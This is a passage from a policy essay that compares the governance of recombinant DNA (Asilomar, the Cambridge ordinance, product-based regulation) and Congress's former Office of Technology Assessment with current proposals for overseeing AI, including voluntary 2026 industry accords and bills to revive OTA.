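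"Small part" understates the scientists' role, since the Cambridge ordinance rests on the NIH guidelines and therefore on Asilomar. The citizens added inspections, penalties and coverage of everyone in the city. Companies might have come to be near Harvard and MIT whatever the rules were, but the rules do not seem to have deterred them. When the city extended its ordinance to commercial manufacturers in 1981, the biotechnology company Biogen was planning to move to East Cambridge. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*, the chairman of the city's committee believed that Biogen was still interested.

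In *CRISPR Democracy*, Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut (2015) focus on which questions the Asilomar organizers asked more than on who made the rules. Their essay is about gene editing, not AI. They wrote it when the National Academy of Sciences was planning a summit on CRISPR, a cheap and precise way to alter genes, and leading biologists were citing Asilomar as the model. They argue that the 1975 organizers narrowed the discussion to the kind of risk molecular biologists knew best, an accidental escape from the laboratory. The agenda excluded ethics and biosecurity, and nobody took up the deliberate release of modified organisms or what patents might mean for farmers. Because the subject was containment, biologists were the obvious authorities, and they could dismiss people with other concerns as ignorant of the science. Senator Edward Kennedy complained at the time that the scientists were making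 public policy "in private."

Berg and Singer reply that the organizers deliberately left out ethics because time was short and the applications were still speculative. This is a fair defense for some topics, such as altering human embryos, but a poor one for biosecurity. Cobb (2025) notes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons program and that the Soviet delegates at Asilomar were involved in it. Commercial interests were also more immediate than the agenda suggested. A few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly applied for a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out, self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quick.

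Jasanoff and colleagues overstate their case when they write that the difference between laboratory and industrial scale never entered the discussion. The scientists warned in the conference's summary that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems, but they left the question for later.

The criticism also applies to Cambridge. The city gave ordinary residents a real say, but they were still largely answering the question biologists had posed. Sullivan asked the board to consider whether P3 research might harm public health in the city, and the board's recommendations were about containment.

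### Regulating the product and not the process

Jasanoff and colleagues see the same narrow question in later US law. In 1986 the Reagan administration adopted the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which relied on existing laws instead of asking Congress for a new one on genetic engineering. The framework divided the work among the agencies that already enforced those laws, with the Food and Drug Administration responsible for foods and drugs, the Environmental Protection Agency for pesticides, and the Department of Agriculture for plants. Agencies were to regulate products rather than the process that made them, so they would judge a modified tomato by its properties, regardless of how someone had altered its genes.

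*CRISPR Democracy* calls this an "end-of-pipe" approach, which looks for danger only where something comes out. Officials had learned from Asilomar to consider research safe as long as the organisms stayed inside, and the framework left research with almost no other oversight. When companies were ready to plant modified crops, US agencies approved them with little public debate, and activists had to sue to obtain environmental reviews that the law already required. Elsewhere protesters destroyed test plots, consumers boycotted the food and governments restricted American imports. Jasanoff and colleagues interpret these disputes as the public reopening everything that Asilomar had left out. Shobita Parthasarathy, a scholar of technology policy, makes a similar argument in a 2025 editorial. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), she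 adds that some governments contested the patents on modified crops and some countries imposed moratoria or bans.

The link from Asilomar to the crop disputes is plausible but weak. The Reagan administration disliked new regulation and had its own reasons to prefer existing laws. Jasanoff and colleagues also acknowledge that the public has accepted medical biotechnology, such as insulin made by modified bacteria, more readily than modified crops. Both came after the same conference, so the difference must partly come from what people expected to gain from each.

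In practice, the agencies did not follow the principle. Berg and Singer complained in 1995 that regulators still demanded more of plants with a few known changes made by rDNA methods than of conventionally bred plants, which probably contained unknown changes. The two scientists considered this scientifically indefensible.

Neither essay applies the distinction to AI, so any lesson for AI is an inference from their accounts. A product-based rule would regulate what people do with AI models, not how the models are trained. The Food and Drug Administration would review X-ray-reading programs as medical devices, and banking regulators would judge loan-approval programs by the loans they approve. This would work reasonably well for single-purpose tools but badly for a general model that can read X-rays, write software and help plan a cyberattack, because no single agency would be responsible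 for all of it. The rule would also miss harm that occurs before there is a product, such as the theft of a model or damage it causes during testing.

In biotechnology, the NIH guidelines covered laboratory work while the agencies covered products. AI would need comparable guidelines for development. A process-based rule, such as the training threshold in California's S.B. 1047, applies early enough to cover development but is open to Berg and Singer's objection, since it may burden a harmless system because of how it was made.

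### From gene splicing to AI

Berg pointed out that most rDNA researchers in the 1970s worked in public institutions, which helped because they could meet and speak openly. Quartz contrasts this with AI, where most scientists work for private companies and OpenAI has cited competition as a reason not to explain how it trained a model. Public employment also made the rules easier to enforce, because the NIH could attach them to its grants. No public funder has that kind of power over the leading AI companies. But Cambridge regulated private manufacturers in 1981 without funding their research. Berg's point is therefore a strong reason to doubt that AI companies can govern themselves, but a much weaker one to doubt that governments can regulate them.

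AI researchers have already tried to use the Asilomar name. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, held a conference at Asilomar that produced 23 principles for beneficial AI. *Getting democracy wrong* (2024) criticizes the principles as a way to promote longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions), limit public involvement and strengthen industry's control over the rules. The first two charges resemble the complaint about the 1975 conference, that the people who called the meeting also set the agenda.

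The 2017 conference also lacked what made the original useful. In 1975 the participants sorted experiments by risk, said what precautions each required and listed some that nobody should do yet, and a funding agency was waiting to adopt the result. A laboratory could not use the 23 principles from 2017 to decide whether to cancel a particular training run. Quartz observes that AI still needs an industry-wide agreement on which research is hazardous and how to limit it.

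For the fiftieth anniversary in February 2025, organizers tried to correct the narrowness of the first conference. Cobb, who attended, describes 300 people from six continents, including social scientists, activists, artists and members of Indigenous groups. They discussed biological weapons, AI in biotechnology, synthetic cells and public involvement, and produced 27 "entreaties," each supported by at least a tenth of the participants. The most detailed proposed ways to govern AI in biotechnology. But the meeting adopted no common rules, and participants could only set out both sides of the debate over reviving extinct animals. Jasanoff and colleagues are right that a narrow agenda leaves out things that matter, but a narrow agenda also allowed the 1975 conference to reach a decision.

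Cobb thinks a technology should be debated before it becomes a business, and that it is too late to do this for AI. He writes that little can be done now until the harms become overwhelming. The Cambridge ordinance gives some support to his case for early debate, because the city had rules and a committee in place before Biogen arrived. But he is too pessimistic about acting later, since governments have often regulated established industries, though usually against more resistance.

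Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that scientific self-regulation can win acquiescence for a while but has bred distrust in the long run. He co-wrote *CRISPR Democracy*, so this restates an earlier judgment more than it confirms it. In a July 2026 article, excerpted in MIT STS's *Michael John Gorman Publishes Op-Ed in the Observer* (2026), the director of the MIT Museum calls Cambridge's debate a forgotten blueprint for AI. The main difficulty, he says, is that rDNA in 1976 was a problem in a handful of laboratories, while AI is already in clinics, courts and classrooms. A city could inspect a P3 laboratory, but it has no such authority over a model that its residents use from a data center in another state. The part of the blueprint that transfers best is Sullivan's reason for appointing laypeople, which was that experts who disagree about a hazard cannot also judge it neutrally.

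### Voluntary restraint in 2026

Two recent cases show what AI companies will agree to without a law. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. On December 3 the White House and the companies set deadlines. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models by December 31. By January 31, 2027, minimum standards for internal controls are due, and an independent committee of each company's board should have met to review compliance.

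The accord halts no research, so it resembles the 1976 guidelines more than the 1974 moratorium. An external auditor is a step toward the outside inspection that Cambridge required, but each company hires its own, and the December milestones include no fines, no power to close anything and no role for the public. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. If it does, it will turn the developers' commitments into official rules, as the NIH did.

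Anthropic's restraint looks more like a moratorium. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

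The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though its forecasters think this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research. The forecasters expect that if Anthropic kept to this throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

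These results come from a speculative model built by a group that wants a much longer pause. They also don't measure whether a pause would achieve Amodei's stated purpose. Six weeks of security work could make the next model harder to steal even if dangerous capabilities arrived only three days later.

The biologists' moratorium applied to named experiments in every laboratory, and an international meeting decided when to lift it. Anthropic chose its own delay and its own standard, and its competitors are free to carry on. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing everyone at once. Amodei rejects a general pause but wants legislation that would require outside testing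 and let the government block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.

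## The Office of Technology Assessment and calls to bring it back

The kind of legislation Amodei wants would leave Congress to decide which tests of an AI model are adequate and which risks are unacceptable. From 1972 to 1995, Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to advise it on such technical matters. The OTA's founders worried more about the White House than about companies. In the 1960s, most proposals for new technology and most of the experts who testified about them came from the executive branch. Representative Charles Mosher complained in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies.

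### How OTA produced a report

Under the 1972 act, the chair of any congressional committee could request a study, either alone or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. OTA's board could also start one, as could its director after consulting the board, but an ordinary member of Congress could not. The board had three senators and three representatives from each party. It appointed the director and took advice from a council made up of ten outside experts and the heads of two other congressional agencies. This account comes from *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), a history by the Congressional Research Service, which some lawmakers wanted to take over OTA's work.

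For each study, OTA assembled an advisory panel of experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another. Contractors supplied much of the specialized analysis. In the early years they also wrote the reports, but congressional staff found these too technical, so OTA's employees took over the writing. Outside reviewers checked each draft. The published report described several policy options and their likely consequences but did not recommend one. Peter Blair, a former assistant director, says in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that only the first assessment made recommendations, and that the office soon considered this a mistake.

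OTA took years to earn the trust of both parties. Erica Goldman recounts in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) that by 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. The board then stopped taking part in hiring and in the choice of panels. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper that cast doubt on whether President Reagan's planned missile shield would work, and OTA refused. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, accused some OTA staff of political bias. Three analysts picked by the director to review the paper defended it, but Heritage considered them also unsympathetic to missile defense.

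OTA's budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, although adjusted for inflation it peaked in 1992. From 1985 Congress capped the staff at 143, not counting contractors. The office produced about 750 documents, including full assessments, background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings. A full assessment usually took at least 18 months.

Some of this work reached legislators. When Congress was debating clean air legislation in the late 1980s, committee staff from both parties asked OTA's analysts how specific provisions would affect individual states. According to Blair, one senator called the analysts "shared staff."

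### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and promised to shrink the government, starting with Congress. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, said other agencies did the same work as OTA, though he admitted the office had "done a good job." Supporters tried to save it by moving most of its analysts to the Congressional Research Service on a budget of $15 million. The Senate committee objected that a merger would harm the Research Service because the two used such different methods, and the plan failed.

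Blair gives other reasons for the closure. OTA cost about 1 percent of the legislative budget, but closing it let Republicans say they had abolished an entire agency. It had worked mainly for committee leaders, many of whom lost their positions, and the many new members did not know what it was. Its reports were often late. He does not think the missile defense dispute was decisive. Granger Morgan, another former OTA staffer, gives that dispute more weight in Duffany's *Bring back the OTA* (2025).

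These explanations are compatible. Old grievances could have made some Republicans glad to see OTA go, while its small constituency meant that few members fought for it. Packard's claim of duplication has held up worst, because the gap OTA left suggests that other agencies had not been doing its work. Congress turned to the National Academies more often for a while, then returned to its earlier level of use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002 and had completed only 16 by April 2020.

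Congress never repealed the 1972 act. It could legally reopen OTA by giving it money and appointing a board.

### The polygraph and facial recognition

OTA appears in the third of Aidinoff and Kaiser's historical cases, the polygraph. John Larson, a physiology student and police officer, built his version in 1921. It recorded blood pressure continuously so an operator could look for changes from a baseline. Larson tried it on residents of a boardinghouse where someone had stolen a diamond. One woman's blood pressure dropped during her interrogation, and after days of further questioning she confessed. Reporters called the machine the "lie detector," a name Larson disliked. The police chief of Berkeley, California, adopted it, hoping it would make police work look scientific, and employers began using it to screen applicants.

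Judges were more cautious about the polygraph. When James Frye, a murder defendant, offered a polygraph result to support his claim that police had coerced his confession, the court rejected the result. The case established that scientific evidence must come from methods generally accepted by scientists, but this rule applied only in court. In 1983 OTA reported "limited scientific evidence for establishing the validity of polygraph testing" and estimated that employers outside the federal government gave more than a million tests a year. A 2003 National Academies review helped keep the polygraph out of courtrooms.

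Aidinoff and Kaiser describe this history as the "unchecked propagation of an unreliable technology," but they omit what Congress did next. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 barred most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants and employees. It exempted government employers entirely and made exceptions for some security firms, drug companies and theft investigations. Unions and civil liberties groups had campaigned for such a law, so OTA's report was at most one influence on it. The law weakens Aidinoff and Kaiser's claim that the polygraph spread unchecked, but the 67 years between Larson's machine and the law support their demand for regular reviews.

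The essay describes the same pattern in facial recognition. Courts may limit its use as evidence, but police departments buy commercial systems, schools monitor students with them, and some employers use them in hiring. Police have wrongly arrested several Black men after false matches. The essay cites a study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, that tested nearly 200 algorithms. False matches were a hundred times more common for images of men from West Africa than for images of men from Eastern Europe, and more common for women than for men.

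NIST published those figures in December 2019, and developers have released many new versions since. Even in 2019 the gap varied greatly between algorithms, so the hundredfold figure never described every product, and it is no guide to those on sale in 2026. Aidinoff and Kaiser's statement that police use of facial recognition is unregulated was also too broad when they made it in 2024. San Francisco had banned its police from using it in 2019, and several other cities and states had set limits.

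The two technologies also fail in different ways. Nobody has shown that lying produces a distinctive bodily response, so better sensors might not make the polygraph reliable. Faces do differ, and better software can tell them apart with fewer mistakes, so a finding like OTA's in 1983 could quickly go out of date for facial recognition. A perfectly accurate system would also make it easier to track people, a civil rights problem that no accuracy test would detect.

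### Citizens or auditors

Aidinoff and Kaiser do not ask for OTA's return, but other contributors to the magazine have argued for years about what should replace it. Richard Sclove's *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (Fall 2010), which does not mention AI, criticizes the office for being slow and argues that its appearance of objectivity concealed value judgments. OTA's analysts routinely considered economic growth, efficiency and national security, for example, but not job satisfaction, parenting or the power of corporations over their workers. Sclove objects to OTA choosing some values over others without saying so, not to using values in an assessment.

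His remedy is participatory technology assessment, in which panels of informed laypeople deliberate and report. The Danish Board of Technology, which advised Denmark's parliament, developed a widely copied version in the 1980s. It recruited about 15 people who roughly reflected the population, gave them reading material and let them question experts in public. The panel wrote its own recommendations. Such panels influenced Danish limits on genetic screening by employers and insurers. Unlike the Cambridge board that reviewed gene splicing, they had no specific local research to approve.

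Sclove's main American example is a 2008 forum on using technologies such as nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. Organizers recruited 74 laypeople from six states. They met in person over two weekends and online for nine two-hour sessions, and each state's group wrote its own conclusions. The forum cost about $500,000, compared with Sclove's figure of $700,000 to $1.4 million for a typical OTA study. The share of participants who expected the benefits of enhancement to exceed the risks fell from 82% to 66%.

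That is a change of about a dozen people. It suggests that deliberation can change opinions, but it doesn't show whether the later opinions were wiser, or whether different experts and readings would have moved them the other way. The forum's written conclusions are probably more useful to a legislator than the percentages. Five of the six groups, for instance, thought treating disease should take priority over enhancement.

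Former OTA staff dispute the claim that they ignored the public. One called the charge "outrageous," and another said participation was a basic principle of the office. But the second meant participation by organized interest groups, and Sclove wants to involve ordinary citizens with no stake in the outcome. He preferred to start with a network of universities, museums and research groups outside Congress, where organizers could experiment without worrying about partisan attacks. He had an interest in this option because he helped found the network.

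GAO took a different route. In 2019, at Congress's direction, it formed a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA). Timothy Persons, who helped direct the team, presented it in the magazine's Fall 2020 issue as ready to fill the gap OTA had left. Three readers replied in *Returning Science and Technology Assessment to Congress* (Winter 2021), again without mentioning AI:

- The head of policy at the Lincoln Network, a technology policy group, praised STAA's growth to more than 100 experts but worried about GAO's cautious culture. He wanted STAA to have more autonomy, with its own funding line, hiring powers and congressional oversight board.
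- Sclove argued that Congress also needs help with ethical and social questions, and that GAO could not take these on without risking its reputation for impartiality. He proposed a separate body with ethicists, historians and lay panels.
- A visiting scholar at the Environmental Law Institute thought national offices too narrow for pandemics, cybersecurity and other problems that cross borders. He proposed a global body with staff on loan from national offices, at a cost of $10 million to $15 million over several years.

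Sclove's objection is the hardest for STAA to answer. More staff would not help, because Congress trusts the auditors for their neutrality. For AI, the proposed global body could share assessments among countries, but it would have no authority over a company that refused to share information.

### AI and the proposals of 2026

AI has since become a leading argument for OTA's return. MeriTalk reported that Representative Mark Takano cited generative AI as a reason when he and Senator Thom Tillis backed a revival bill in the 2023–2024 Congress. Takano's 2019 bill to revive OTA had 50 Democratic cosponsors and one Republican, but later versions attracted 31 and then 11, all Democrats. The House approved $6 million for OTA in 2019, but the final budget left it out.

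On October 29, 2026, Takano introduced another bill, with three Democratic cosponsors and one Republican, Jay Obernolte. It would rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service. Scientists and engineers on leave from universities or companies could serve there for up to a year. The bill specifies no funding. Congress had about two months left to pass it when Takano introduced it.

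Supporters have most recently asked for $6 million a year. Zach Graves, a longtime advocate of revival, thinks an equivalent of the old office would now cost closer to $100 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* (2026). Six million dollars could pay for a small start, but not for the panels, contractors and reviewers who made OTA's reports credible.

A rival plan would strengthen STAA. In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a congressional commission, released a draft bill and invited members of Congress to sponsor it. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write STAA into law for ten years and authorize $13.4 million annually. It would give the team "complete research independence" and a separate item in GAO's budget requests, and let it hire AI specialists outside the usual civil service rules. Any member of Congress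 could ask for its help. These terms address much of the Lincoln Network's complaint, although the head of GAO would still run the team and no board of legislators would oversee it.

STAA has grown from 49 people to more than 100. GAO told Duffany in September 2025 that it had published close to 40 technology assessments since 2019, along with short explainers, and that it advises congressional staff on AI. That month it released a two-page explainer on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. OTA's reports typically ran to 100 to 300 pages, but a legislator who has to vote next week may find two pages more useful. A House spending bill in 2025 would have cut GAO's budget by 49 percent, however, and GAO's head warned that such a cut would force him to curtail the agency's science and technology work.

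Recent reporting suggests that Congress needs help understanding AI. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that staffers come to him knowing only that their boss wants to "do something on AI." Company briefings often fill the gap. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying the previous year and Google $16.5 million. Moran (2026) calculates in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that six large technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices can use chatbots but not the more advanced tools at the center of the safety debate. An OTA report on AI would not give them access to those tools, but the Senate could do so by changing its own rules.

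### Would Congress use the advice?

The case against reviving OTA is partly political. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) calls revival a last resort and prefers a larger program at GAO, more congressional staff and better hiring. The essay notes that both parties wanted to check the president's power in 1972, and it finds no comparable shared demand now. OTA survived the 1980s by avoiding controversy, but the essay cautions that this approach may also leave an office without defenders. It predicts that a revived OTA would probably face closure again.

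Tudor and Warner (2019), in *The Congressional Futures Office*, think Congress already gets more expert advice than it can absorb. Between 1985 and 2015 committee staff fell by 35 percent, and by 42 percent on the House and Senate science committees. Party leaders also took over much of the legislative work, so about 40 percent of major bills in 2013 and 2014 bypassed committees. Another report that takes two years to write would not help people who have no time to read the existing ones. They therefore oppose simply reviving OTA or relying on STAA alone. They propose a Congressional Futures Office inside Congress that would serve all members and do whatever they most needed, such as a quick technical check of a draft bill.

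Tudor has since moved closer to those who want to revive the OTA. In October 2026 he published *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, which presents AI as a reason to restore the office. The Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* recommends both a stronger STAA and an updated OTA, each with its own specialties.

Tudor and Warner's evidence counts heavily against long reports but less against an office whose experts are available by phone. In the clean air debate, Congress absorbed OTA's advice because the analysts who had written its report were there to apply it to particular provisions. Larger committee staffs would also help, but they can't fully replace a neutral office because they work for one party or the other. Blair compares OTA to a house inspector because Congress has plenty of people offering technical information but needs someone independent to check it.

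Existing agencies can do some of this work. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican on OTA's board, argued in 1995 that GAO could not, because only 4 percent of its staff had doctorates, compared with 58 percent at OTA. Hiring by GAO's STAA team has weakened that argument. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute still calls the team "better than nothing" as a substitute. He adds that Congress could fund its support agencies as much as it liked but does not seem to want to.

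Goldman, who supports revival, accepts that the old office closed because of low demand and wants the new one to build demand from the start. The two-week deadline in Takano's bill should help, but she also cites research showing that efforts to make advice more relevant often make it less credible or less fair. OTA earned trust by letting opponents argue on its panels and sending drafts to outside reviewers, which it could not have done in two weeks. A sensible compromise would be to base quick answers on a stock of slower, reviewed work that the office updates often. Germany's parliamentary technology office published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT's release, so a serious assessment doesn't have to take two years.

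Assessing AI could also require subpoenas, which OTA never used. The 1972 act lets the board subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, and because the board is evenly divided, that requires support from both parties. OTA mostly needed data from federal agencies, and a committee chair on the board could usually persuade a reluctant agency to provide it. Much of what an AI assessor would need, such as internal test results and incident records, belongs to private companies. Without a way to compel disclosure, a new office would have to rely on what those companies chose to share, much as congressional staff do now.
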